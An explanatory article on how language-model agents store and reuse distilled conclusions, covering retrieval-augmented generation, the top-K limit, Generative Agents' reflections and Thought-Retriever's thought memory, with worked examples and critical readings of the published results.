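# Agent memory built from distilled thoughts: how language-model agents store and reuse their own conclusions

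## Retrieving documents and retrieving conclusions

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over many steps. The model reads a request, takes an action such as searching the web, running code or replying to a person, and uses the result to choose its next action. Agent memory is whatever the program keeps from one task or conversation for use in a later one. The simplest kind is the raw history of what the agent read, said and did. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also built agents that write short texts about that history (a conclusion, a lesson, a note on a user's preferences) and look those texts up when a new request arrives.

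Agents need a store outside the model because the model doesn't carry anything over from one use to the next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything else the model uses has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that a single window is far too small for what an agent accumulates. In an experiment in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), 8,000 short facts overflowed a limit of 200,000 tokens. A larger window only partly solves the problem. Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) noted in *RAPTOR* that models tended to underuse information buried in a long input, and that long inputs are slow and expensive to process. The first point concerns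 the models of that time, but rereading everything for every question still takes time and money.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program finds stored text relevant to a query and places it in the model's input before the model answers. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the name for models that combine the knowledge in their weights with a separate, searchable memory. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, call the simplest version "naive RAG", which remains the standard baseline for memory systems.

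Document retrieval begins before anyone asks a question, when the program cuts the text into chunks, fixed-length passages that it will store and retrieve as units. In RAPTOR, a chunk holds 100 tokens, and a sentence that would exceed the limit moves whole into the next chunk. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the text so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The program saves the embeddings in a database alongside the chunks.

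When a query arrives, the same embedding model converts it too. Call the query's list q and a chunk's list c. The program scores each chunk, most often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when they are treated as arrows in space, so the score depends only on their directions. With two-number lists, a query at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against a chunk at (0.8, −0.6). The program ranks the chunks by score and puts the top K into the context window with the question, where the designer chooses K. The model then writes its answer.

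This works very well for a fact that sits in one place. *Facts as First Class Objects* reports that RAG with K = 5 answered every question correctly on collections of 100 to 10,000 facts. The same method did poorly on a set of facts that differed only in a number or in the variant of a mutation. Their embeddings had cosine similarities above 0.97 with one another, and the top-ranked fact was the right one only 20% of the time.

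### When the answer needs more than K chunks

Near-duplicates are a special case. A more general limit lies in K itself, and an invented conversation is enough to show it.

In chunk 1 of a conversation in April, a user asks an agent to find somewhere for lunch near the station and says, "My father's visiting and he's on crutches, so nothing with stairs." In chunk 2, the agent suggests Bellamy's, a restaurant that is all on the ground floor and has a table at one. In chunk 3, the user replies, "We tried that one in March and he couldn't hear a word anyone said. Somewhere quieter?" In chunk 4, the agent books the Customs House, and the user adds, "Thanks. The cast comes off in June, or so the doctor thinks, and then he can do steps again."

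In May the user asks where to take her father for a birthday dinner the following week. A good answer depends on all four chunks. If K is 2, the program can supply only two, most likely chunks 1 and 2, because one mentions a father and a meal and the other describes a restaurant, while chunks 3 and 4 refer to the father only as "he". The model would then read about a man who can't manage stairs and a restaurant that has none, so it might well recommend Bellamy's.

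Researchers describe such a result with two fractions. Precision is the share of the retrieved chunks that the question needed, here 2 out of 2. Recall is the share of the needed chunks that the program retrieved, here 2 out of 4. *Thought-Retriever* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) motivates its memory system with a similar example, in which four chunks are necessary and there is room for only two. Recall can be far lower in larger collections. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) describes a recruiter who asks for the youngest candidate in a folder of CVs. The answer depends on every CV, so if the folder holds more than K of them, the model can't be sure who is youngest.

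Raising K doesn't help much with questions of this kind. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) reports that larger values of K brought in more of the relevant chunks but barely changed the accuracy of naive RAG's answers on one of the test sets. For another retrieval system, accuracy eventually fell as more irrelevant text came in. Koshorek and colleagues instead have a model convert each document into a row of a database, which a formal query can then count or sort. This suits CVs and hotel listings, where every document has the same fields, better than it suits a rambling chat about a father's knee.

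An agent can also search more than once, using the first results to look for what is missing. This weakens the top-K argument, because K limits each search, not the whole inquiry. In the example, an agent that had retrieved Bellamy's could search for that name and might find the complaint. But it has to suspect there is something to find, and it repeats the work each time a related question comes up.

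### Distilled entries

The alternative is to do that work once and keep the result. A distilled entry is a stored text that a model wrote from past interactions. Published systems call their entries thoughts, reflections, insights or simply memories. For the conversation above, a model might write:

> The user's father has trouble hearing in noisy restaurants, and Bellamy's was too loud for him. He also needs a place without stairs until about June.

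The agent can now retrieve one entry instead of four chunks. The entry is also more likely to rank high for the question about the birthday, because it contains "Bellamy's" where chunk 3 had only "that one" and "the user's father" where chunks 3 and 4 had "he". Feng and colleagues use the term "root source" for the raw chunks from which an entry ultimately derives. If those chunks count as covered, recall rises from one half to one. This overstates what was retrieved, though, because it treats the entry as containing everything in the four chunks, including what the model left out.

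The entry leaves out quite a lot. It doesn't record where the family had lunch in the end, so it can't help a user who asks for "that place you booked in April". June was a doctor's guess that the user passed on with some doubt, and the entry conveys that doubt only with the word "about". The trouble with hearing is inferred from one bad lunch, and there may have been a party at the next table. Someone who reads chunk 3 can consider that possibility, but the entry presents the conclusion as settled. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a long survey, notes that summaries keep the gist but lose detail, which limits their use where exact evidence matters.

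The losses grow as the material gets longer and more disordered. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, joined separate chat sessions into longer and more tangled ones and gave them to Mem0, a system that rewrites dialogue into short memories. As the input grew, Mem0 produced fewer entries, each containing less, and the answers based on them got worse. Writing entries also takes a lot of computation. To process a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the models behind four such systems had to read between 2 and 21 times that amount. Researchers disagree about whether the entries improve answers enough over raw chunks to justify this extra processing.

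Five steps are enough to describe any system that keeps distilled entries, though the details differ widely. First, a model forms an entry, which may happen after every answer, at the end of a task, or in the background between conversations. The system then filters out entries that are empty, doubtful or redundant. It stores the rest as a plain list, a database of embeddings, or a network of linked notes. It retrieves some of them for a later query, often with the same top-K search that RAG uses on chunks. Finally, it may revise entries that are out of date, for example by deleting the sentence about stairs once the user's cast comes off. Some systems skip a step, and revision is the easiest to leave out because a store that only grows will still run.

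Hu and colleagues describe the cycle as three operations. A formation operation F takes the current memory M and new material φ and produces candidate entries. An evolution operation E merges these into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what seems to be of little use, so the next state of the memory is E(F(M, φ)). A retrieval operation R then selects whatever suits the current situation and task from the memory. The operations form a loop because what R selects influences the agent's next answer, which is part of the material from which the model writes its next entries. Classical RAG lacks this loop because it searches a collection that somebody else maintains, although Hu and colleagues concede that RAG and agent memory have become hard to tell apart.

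### Summary trees, compaction and training

Other techniques that condense text are easy to mistake for this one. The most similar is the summary tree, which a model builds from documents before any query arrives. *Walking Down the Memory Maze* (Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) describes MemWalker, a system that cuts a long text into segments of about 1,000 tokens and has a model summarise each one. The model then summarises groups of summaries, repeating this until a single summary covers the whole text. To answer a question, the model starts at the top, reads the summaries one level down, picks the most promising branch, and turns back if that branch doesn't help. On the longer stories in QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, MemWalker answered 73.6% of questions correctly, against 64.8% when the same model received retrieved raw segments. A simpler method, giving the model only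 as much of the end of each story as would fit, came close at 72.5%.

Sarthi and colleagues' RAPTOR system groups chunks with similar embeddings, even if they are far apart in the text, and a chunk can belong to several groups. A model summarises each group, the system embeds the summaries, and the process repeats. At query time, the system searches chunks and summaries together by similarity, so it can retrieve a detail for a narrow question or an overview for a broad one. For example, a few short passages from Cinderella can't explain how she reached her happy ending. Combined with GPT-4, RAPTOR beat the previous best result on QuALITY by 20 percentage points. About 4% of its summaries contained small fabrications, which had no discernible effect on the answers.

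These summary trees get past the top-K limit in much the same way as distilled entries, by combining many chunks into one retrievable text. But a tree depends only on the documents, whereas distilled entries depend on what an agent was asked, what it tried and what it was told. Feng and colleagues' main objection to trees is that a grouping fixed in advance may separate chunks that a later question needs together.

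Compaction happens within a single conversation. As the text approaches the limit of the context window, the program has the model summarise the older part and replaces that part with the summary. Hu and colleagues class this as working memory, the management of context within a single episode. The summary stays in the window until the conversation ends, so the program doesn't need to search for it. It may be written in the same way as a distilled entry, and it becomes one if the program saves it and looks it up in a later conversation.

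An agent's developers can also put experience into the model's weights by training it further. The model then needs no lookup, and it may apply what it has learned more flexibly. But developers can inspect, correct or delete individual text entries, such as the line about Bellamy's, which they can't do with lessons stored in weights. Text entries also work with commercial models whose weights customers can't change. In machine learning, "distillation" traditionally means training a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, but writing a distilled entry involves no training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to cover lessons and skills that one agent passes to another as text or code.

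### Conversational and experiential memory

The note about the father records something about a person, but agents also keep notes about how to do things. Hu and colleagues treat these as separate functions of memory. Their "user factual memory", more commonly called conversational memory, holds a person's identity, preferences, habits and past commitments, so that the agent doesn't ask the same question twice or contradict itself. Experiential memory holds what the agent can learn from earlier tasks to do better on later ones. It is built from trajectories, each of which is the full sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions on one task. An agent may store trajectories whole, as cases to imitate, or turn them into reusable code. Distilled entries, which are strategies and lessons in plain language, fall between these two forms.

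Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, illustrate the difference with a quadratic equation, 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0. An agent with conversational memory can recall the solutions it gave last time, roughly 0.28 and −1.78. An agent with experiential memory recalls that the quadratic formula solved the problem, which helps with every other quadratic equation.

Luo and colleagues give a longer example from software maintenance. A coding agent has to adapt a program to a new version of a library that no longer includes a function the program uses. It replaces the function everywhere, and the test for that change passes, but the full test suite then shows that something else has broken. The agent undoes the replacement, adds a small adapter instead, and reruns the full suite, which passes. Most of that trajectory is of no use afterwards. A lesson worth keeping might read: "When a library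 drops a function, try a local adapter before replacing every call, and run the full test suite before calling it done."

The two kinds of entry need different checks. One can check a conversational entry against the transcript to see whether the user said it. The advice about adapters is good only if agents that follow it succeed more often, which no transcript can show. To write such advice, a system also needs some signal of whether the original attempt succeeded. Benchmarks differ in the same way. *EvoMemBench* (2026) lists LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two widely used tests, as question answering over the record of many chat sessions, while Wei and colleagues give agents a stream of tasks and measure whether earlier ones help with later ones. A high score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do on the other. Some entries belong to both kinds. For example, a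 user who tells a coding agent never to replace calls wholesale has stated a preference and also given it a lesson about the job.

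## Generative Agents: reflections on observed events

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that stored conclusions alongside raw history. It simulated a small town in a game world called Smallville, where 25 characters, each run by its own agent, lived for two days of game time. They cooked breakfast, went to work, discussed an election and invited one another to a party. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character's job, family and acquaintances, and everything else had to come from the language model and whatever the agent had stored. The researchers wanted the characters to behave believably, as a player might hope the minor characters in a video game would. For example, a character who hears about a neighbour's photography project should ask how it is going the next time they meet.

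### The memory stream

Each agent has a memory stream, a list of records in plain English. Each record contains a short text, its creation time and when it was last retrieved. Most records are observations of the agent's own actions and nearby events. For example, the stream of Isabella Rodriguez, who works in a café, might include "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". The stream also holds plans, which keep the agent's actions consistent over the day. Without a plan, the model would choose each action separately, and a student called Klaus Mueller would have lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one.

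The stream soon outgrew the context window of the model, a version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). Summarising the whole stream worked badly. When the researchers asked Isabella what she was passionate about, the summary led to a bland answer about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When the model received a few well-chosen records instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

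To choose those records, the program scores the whole stream against the agent's current situation. Naive RAG uses similarity alone, but Park and colleagues add two more terms:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and of a text describing the situation. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record, so recency halves roughly every 138 game hours. For importance, the program prompts the model to rate each new record from 1 (mundane, such as brushing teeth) to 10 (poignant, such as a break-up). The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all 1.

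An importance of 8 would swamp a recency that can't exceed 1, so the program first rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the records:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose Ruth, an invented shopkeeper, sees her neighbour Owen come in, and the program has to decide what she says. One record, three days old, reads "Owen told Ruth that he has lost his job" and has an importance of 8. Another, two hours old, reads "Owen walked past the shop with his dog" and has an importance of 2. The program hasn't retrieved either record since creating it, and both have a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the situation. Across the whole stream, h ranges from 0 to 168 hours, importance from 1 to 10 and cosine similarity from 0.70 to 0.90.

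| | Lost his job | Walked past with his dog |
|---|---|---|
| Recency before scaling | 0.995^72 = 0.70 | 0.995^2 = 0.99 |
| Recency, scaled | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Importance, scaled | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Relevance, scaled | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score | 2.00 | 1.84 |

The older record scores higher, so if there is room for only one, Ruth will ask about the job. But the ranking depends on the other records in the stream. If no record had an h above 72 hours, the news about the job would get 0 for recency and lose 1.53 to 1.83, and Ruth might remark on the dog.

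Retrieving a record resets its h to zero, so frequently used records stay near the top. The importance rating never changes, as *MEMOIR* (2026) points out, so the record of a break-up keeps its 9 or 10 even if the couple get back together. *MEMOIR* describes a system that keeps updating importance as the agent works.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems based on retrieval still use the formula, but its benefits don't always justify the extra model calls. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the score for coding agents, weighting relevance six times as heavily as recency and leaving out reflection. On the eight tasks with complete results, the agents repeated about as many tool calls as they did under a simple rule that dropped the oldest material first. Rating importance took 285 extra model calls, more than the 198 the agents needed for the work itself.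 Repeated tool calls are only a rough measure, because they don't show whether the agent fixed the code.

### From observations to reflections

Agents that had only observations to draw on were poor at making inferences. In Park and colleagues' example, a user asks Klaus which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. Klaus picks Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory, because they interact most often, although only in passing. Maria would be a better choice because she shares Klaus's interest in research. No single observation records this shared interest, so the agent has to infer it from many observations of the two of them at work.

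The system draws such inferences periodically and stores them as reflections. (Reflexion, another 2023 system, uses the word for lessons from failed attempts.) A round of reflection starts when the importance ratings of new events add up to more than 150. That takes about 75 events rated 2 but only 19 rated 8, so an eventful day prompts more reflection than a quiet one. The agents reflected two or three times a day. Reflection starts without anyone asking a question, as does the rewriting that ChatGPT and Claude now do between conversations.

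To begin a round, the program gives the model the 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them. For Klaus, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is. The program then uses each question to query the memory stream, which can retrieve records much older than the latest 100. It numbers the retrieved records and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program saves each insight in the stream as a new record, with pointers to the supporting records.

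Since reflections are stored as ordinary records, the program can retrieve them both when a character acts and when it reflects again. Record 2 in the example, that Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification, was an earlier reflection. Repeated rounds of reflection therefore build a tree. Its leaves are observations of Klaus reading, writing and talking to a librarian, and the statement that he is highly dedicated to research is near the top. Following the pointers all the way down leads to what Feng and colleagues call the root source.

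Du recommends such citations as a defence against self-reinforcing error, in which a mistaken reflection shapes later decisions in ways that help it persist. A citation makes a conclusion easier to check but doesn't ensure that it follows from the evidence. Park and colleagues describe no step that tests a reflection against the records it cites or removes it once events contradict it. If Klaus dropped gentrification for medieval history, the old reflection would stay in the memory stream and at most rank lower in retrieval.

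The memory stream keeps every observation, but it also stores reflections in the same list, and both compete for space in the context window. Later papers sometimes describe the system as if it stored only raw material. Feng and colleagues cite it among agents that need persistent memory and write that these frameworks "typically store raw observations or unprocessed interaction logs". *LAMB* (2026) groups it with systems that keep the full record and lists separately the methods that distill experience. *G-Memory* (2025) correctly describes it as holding both raw and reflective memory, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists it under both direct recording and distillation. Because the two kinds of record can be separated, Park and colleagues could measure what the agents lost without reflections.

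### Interviews with the agents

At the end of the two days, the researchers interviewed the agents using 25 questions in five groups: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises (such as a burning breakfast) and reflection. Four versions of each agent answered. One had the full memory stream, one had no reflections, one had neither reflections nor plans, and one had nothing from the stream. For comparison, a crowdworker watched a replay of the agent's life and wrote answers in its voice.

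The researchers then recruited 100 people online. Each participant watched a replay of one character's life and had access to its entire memory stream. Participants saw one question from each group with all five answers, which they ranked from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rank players. Two versions with the same rating should each win about half of their comparisons.

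| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory stream | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Nothing from the stream | 21.21 |

Removing reflections lowered the agents' TrueSkill rating by 3.01 points. A formula in the TrueSkill documentation converts such a gap into a chance of winning. With a default setting given on Docs.rs, the full version would beat the version without reflections about 69% of the time. This figure is approximate because Park and colleagues don't report the setting they used.

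Removing plans as well lowered the score by another 1.24 points, and removing observations lowered it by a further 4.43. The observations therefore seem to have contributed more than the conclusions drawn from them. However, the researchers removed the parts in only one order, and a different order might have changed how much each removal lowered the score.

All the differences between pairs were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The paper reports an effect size of about eight standard deviations between the best and worst versions, but the printed ratings would give about twelve. In any case, TrueSkill's standard deviations measure uncertainty about a rating, not how much the answers varied. The crowdworkers were a check on basic competence, and the researchers had to replace four of their 25 sets of answers because they were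 incoherent or out of character, so the results don't mean that the agents were better than people at playing a role.

Reflections helped Maria answer an interview question about what to get Wolfgang for his birthday. Without them, she said she didn't know what he liked, although the two had talked many times. With them, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, one of his interests. One in five interview questions called for this kind of synthesis, and an interview with fewer would probably have shown a smaller loss. On the other hand, the measured loss may be too small, because every version answered from the history that the full system had produced. An agent that had never reflected would have built up a different history over the two days.

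A believable answer can also be false. The raters could look things up in the memory stream, but they had about half an hour to watch the replay and judge 25 answers. Researchers who simulate societies often rely on judgments of believability. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers and found that such judgments were the only main form of validation in 22 of them.

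### Errors and later tests

Many of the remaining errors came from retrieval. Rajiv, a painter, had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom knew that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but wasn't sure there was a party. The program had retrieved the record of his plan to discuss the election but not the record of him hearing about the party.

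The agents also made up details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate and then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. That detail came from the model's training, so a perfect record of events in Smallville wouldn't have prevented it. Complete inventions were rarer. When the researchers asked the agents whether they knew one another, the agents hallucinated 6 of 453 answers.

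Isabella's personality also drifted. Other characters suggested that her party include a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she rarely said no. By the end she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's training, which made it too agreeable. Klaus's published interview is similarly odd. He lists medication development among his inspirations and says Wolfgang has helped him with his research paper over several conversations, though in the reflection example the two had only met in passing. The accounts may come from different runs, but the reflection example is best read as an illustration of the method, not as a measured result.

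Over the two days, knowledge of the party spread from Isabella to 12 other agents. Five of them attended. Four others told the interviewer they were interested, but they had made no plan to go. The researchers didn't run the town without reflections, so this part of the study can't show whether reflections helped spread the news or get guests to the party.

These results come from an early 2023 model and a simulation so short that few reflections had time to go out of date, though it still cost thousands of dollars to run. In *MemBench*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a new implementation of the memory system on multiple-choice questions about a user. Some questions asked for stated facts, and others asked for preferences that the agent had to infer, such as a taste for sweet food from several favourite dishes. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the system answered 91 of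 120 preference questions correctly in one setting, while plain retrieval of raw messages answered 92. On 360 factual questions in the same setting, the system scored 59% and plain retrieval scored 63%. The system also took about a second to store each message, roughly thirty times as long as plain retrieval.

With Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the system's accuracy on the inferred preferences fell from 74% to 33% when the history grew from about 10,000 tokens to 100,000, although the longer test had only 30 such questions. Tan and colleagues suspect that the evidence no longer fit into the context window or that the system had forgotten it.

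## Thought-Retriever: how answers become memory entries

Thought-Retriever writes a distilled entry after answering a question, whereas the agents in Smallville reflected whenever enough important events had accumulated. Feng and colleagues presented a first version in 2024 and published a fuller one in April 2026. The system answers people's questions about a collection of documents, which were mostly academic papers in the researchers' own tests. A good answer often brings together passages from several places, and Thought-Retriever saves the result for the model to use on later questions.

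Feng and colleagues call each entry a thought. They define it as a single piece of knowledge that depends on a particular question, condenses the exchange, and has passed checks for being meaningful and new.

### From a question to a stored thought

The thought memory starts empty and grows alongside the raw chunks, which stay as they are. For each question, the program goes through five steps:

1. It embeds the question, ranks all the raw chunks and all the stored thoughts together by similarity, and puts the top items into the context window.
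2. The model answers the question from those items. Its instructions are to reply "No" if they don't contain enough information.
3. The program calls the model again, this time with only the question and the answer. The model outputs 0 if the answer merely says that there isn't enough information, and 1 if it is an actual answer. After a 1, the model also rewrites the question and answer as a "coherent knowledge point". This is the candidate thought.
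4. The program embeds the candidate and compares it with every raw chunk and every stored thought.
5. It saves the candidate if the mark is 1 and the highest similarity is below 0.85. Otherwise it discards it.

If t is the candidate, c is the mark and x stands for any item already in the collection or the thought memory, the rule in the last step is:

save t if c = 1 and max sim(t, x) < 0.85

The first step ranks raw chunks and thoughts together by the same criteria and reserves no places for either. Unlike the ranking in Generative Agents, it doesn't consider recency or importance. Ideally, a question about a specific number will match the passage that contains that number, and a broad question will match a thought. When the memory is empty, the system works just like naive RAG, so the first person to ask about a topic gets no benefit from the memory.

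In the experiments, the program could retrieve up to eight items, with a combined limit of 2,000 tokens. A raw chunk had about 500 tokens, so four full chunks reached the limit. Thoughts are usually shorter, so more of them fit.

The similarity check keeps the memory from filling with copies. Without it, ten people asking the same question could leave ten near-identical thoughts, and the next search might return eight of them. The limit of 0.85 is high enough to let most candidates through. When the researchers repeatedly drew 50 stored thoughts at random, the average similarity between pairs was 0.32. The project website for the earlier version, by Feng and colleagues, describes only the yes-or-no mark as a condition for saving.

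Thought-Retriever adds one short model call, one embedding and one search to each question. The delay is noticeable, although Feng and colleagues describe the extra work as "little computational overhead". Across five test sets, Thought-Retriever took between 1.85 and 3.50 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.65 to 1.10 seconds for plain retrieval with the same embedding model, Contriever. The difference on any one set was between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds, which the researchers attribute to searching the thought memory and writing new thoughts. The user doesn't have to wait for the writing, because the answer is ready before it starts. Storage is a smaller concern. In the researchers' demonstration system, Arxiv Copilot, 100,000 paper abstracts with their embeddings and index took up less than 1.5 gigabytes.

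### A thought about benchmarks

The paper's worked example starts with a question about what has driven recent progress in natural-language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. The model answered in 36 words that, according to the text, benchmarks such as GLUE had driven the progress "in part", and that their leaderboards rank models by performance. GLUE is a collection of language tests from 2018 with a public leaderboard.

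The second call turned this answer into a 92-word candidate thought, which now describes benchmarks as "a key driver" of progress. It adds that they provide a standardised way to compare models, that the rankings foster "competition and innovation", and that researchers and developers have therefore worked to improve their models. The program saves this version if nothing in storage is too similar.

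A distilled entry is normally shorter than its source, but this one is about two and a half times as long as the answer. The additions must have come from the model's training or from guesswork, because the second call contained only the question and the answer, not the retrieved text.

The answer closely follows two sentences in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), a critique of leaderboards that Feng and colleagues also use as a sample document elsewhere. Right after those sentences, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that the focus on performance has come at the expense of fairness and energy efficiency. They then imagine a task on which two simple models score 78% and 81% and the best model scores 92%. Many people would be glad to have a lightweight model that scored about 85%, but nobody has a leaderboard incentive to build it because it wouldn't top the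 ranking.

The additions have some basis, since Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's abstract does credit benchmarks with encouraging more accurate models. But if someone later asks whether to choose a model by its leaderboard rank, the thought contains only the praise, in a stronger form. The raw chunk would probably contain the objection too, since both are in the same paragraph.

The thought also lacks a date. The original sentence referred to "the past few years" in 2020, and the thought begins "In recent years". If a model retrieves it in 2026, nothing in the text shows which years those were.

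### Root sources and abstraction levels

To check a thought, one needs to know where it came from. That is simple if the model wrote it from raw chunks, but the retrieved items may include older thoughts, which may themselves depend on others. Feng and colleagues therefore define root sources recursively. The root source of a raw chunk K is the chunk itself. The root sources of a thought T are the root sources of all the items that the program retrieved to write it, put together:

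O(K) = {K}

O(T) = the union of O(r) for every retrieved item r

Suppose the program retrieves chunks K1 and K2 for one question, and the model writes a thought, T_old. For a later question, the program retrieves T_old and a third chunk, K3, and the model writes T_new. Then:

O(T_new) = O(T_old) ∪ O(K3) = {K1, K2} ∪ {K3} = {K1, K2, K3}

Anyone who doubts T_new can go back to those three chunks, however many thoughts lie in between. In Generative Agents, the model cited the particular records behind each insight, whereas in Thought-Retriever the program lists everything it retrieved, whether or not the model used it. This list can't leave out a source just because the model didn't cite it, but it can be long. The answer about GLUE apparently depends on two sentences, yet its root sources would include every chunk in the context window at the time.

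Feng and colleagues use the same recursion to measure how far a thought is from the raw text. A raw chunk has an abstraction level of 1. A thought's level is the average level of the items behind it, plus one:

L(T) = 1 + (sum of the levels of the retrieved items) / (number of retrieved items)

A thought written from two raw chunks has a level of 1 + (1 + 1)/2 = 2. If the program later retrieves that thought and one raw chunk, the next thought has a level of 1 + (2 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Levels rise more slowly when most of the retrieved items are raw. For example, a thought written from one level-2 thought and seven raw chunks has a level of 1 + (2 + 7)/8, or about 2.1.

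Thought-Retriever uses this number to test whether broad questions retrieve deeper thoughts. But the number counts rounds of rewriting and doesn't depend on what the text says. If the model answers a trivial question from several old thoughts, the new thought still gets a high level. A thought can also rank below one of its sources. For example, a thought made from a level-4 thought and a raw chunk has a level of 3.5.

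A case study with Arxiv Copilot shows how thoughts build on one another. A user first asks what causes hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The system answers from raw chunks and stores the thought that hallucinations come mainly from a mismatch between what the model learned in training and the text it is given. The user then asks how RAG reduces errors. The system retrieves the first thought along with chunks about RAG, and the model writes a second thought that RAG helps by basing answers on retrieved text, if that text is relevant. Finally, the user asks for the design of a trustworthy medical assistant, without mentioning hallucinations or RAG. The system retrieves the second thought, and the model proposes a RAG system with a strict relevance filter.

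Feng and colleagues suggest that without the stored thoughts, the system might have found only general papers on medical AI. This is a guess, because they don't report a result for the third question with an empty memory. The example also shows how much an answer can depend on earlier questions. A user who had first asked about patient privacy might well have received a different design.

### Four chunks in two places

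Root sources allow the researchers to extend precision and recall, which normally apply to raw chunks, to thoughts and summaries. Let N be the set of chunks that a question needs, and let O be the combined root sources of everything the program retrieved. Then:

precision = |N ∩ O| / |O|

recall = |N ∩ O| / |N|

The bars count the chunks in a set, and N ∩ O contains the chunks that are in both sets.

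In the paper's motivating example, answering a question requires four chunks, K2, K3, K4 and K5, but only two items fit into the context window. Two thoughts can cover all four if one came from K2 and K3 and the other from K4 and K5.

| Two items retrieved | Root sources | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | K2, K3 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Summaries from a tree | K1, K2, K3, K4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
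| Thoughts, with one unneeded chunk | K1, K2, K3, K4, K5 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Well-matched thoughts | K2, K3, K4, K5 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |

The precision and recall values in the first three rows come from Feng and colleagues. The root sources listed for the tree and for the less precise thoughts are simple groupings that would produce those values.

As with the entry about Bellamy's, a recall of 1 can overstate what the program retrieved. Suppose someone asks what critics dislike about leaderboards, and the only chunk needed is the one with Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's objections. Retrieving the thought about GLUE gives a recall of 1 because that chunk is among its root sources, but the thought's text contains none of the objections.

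The gap can widen as thoughts build on other thoughts. A thought written from four full chunks has four root sources. One written from eight such thoughts can have 32, and one written from eight of those can have 256. Those 256 chunks hold about 128,000 tokens, but the thought that has them as root sources may be no longer than the 92 words about GLUE. Recall over root sources is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much of the needed material a thought could reflect.

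### The case against summary trees

Feng and colleagues' objection to summary trees is mainly about MemWalker, in which each summary covers neighbouring chunks of text. If the tree groups K1 with K2 and K3 with K4, a question that requires K2 to K5 retrieves K1 unnecessarily and misses K5. Pairing K2 with K3 and K4 with K5 would have been ideal for this question, but the tree is built before the question is asked, and another question might require a different grouping.

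Some evidence suggests that groupings made for a particular question work better. In *DTCRS*, Luo, Jian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds a tree only after receiving the question. A model first writes a table of contents for the document and decides whether the question needs material from several sections. If so, it splits the question into smaller ones, and the program groups the chunks around their embeddings. The model then summarises each group. With GPT-4o-mini, the system answered 74.7% of the QuALITY questions correctly, against 67.6% for RAPTOR, which uses the same tree for every question. It also wrote about 5 summaries per tree instead of 64, though it must build a new tree for each complex question.

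The same experiments show that summaries don't suit every question. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched a reference answer. Always building a tree raised the score from 13.0 with raw chunks to 22.9 on questions that required the model to compose an answer in its own words. It lowered the score slightly, from 29.6 to 28.0, on questions that a phrase from the paper could answer. Thought-Retriever has no step that sorts questions by type. It relies on similarity to retrieve thoughts for the first type and raw chunks for the second.

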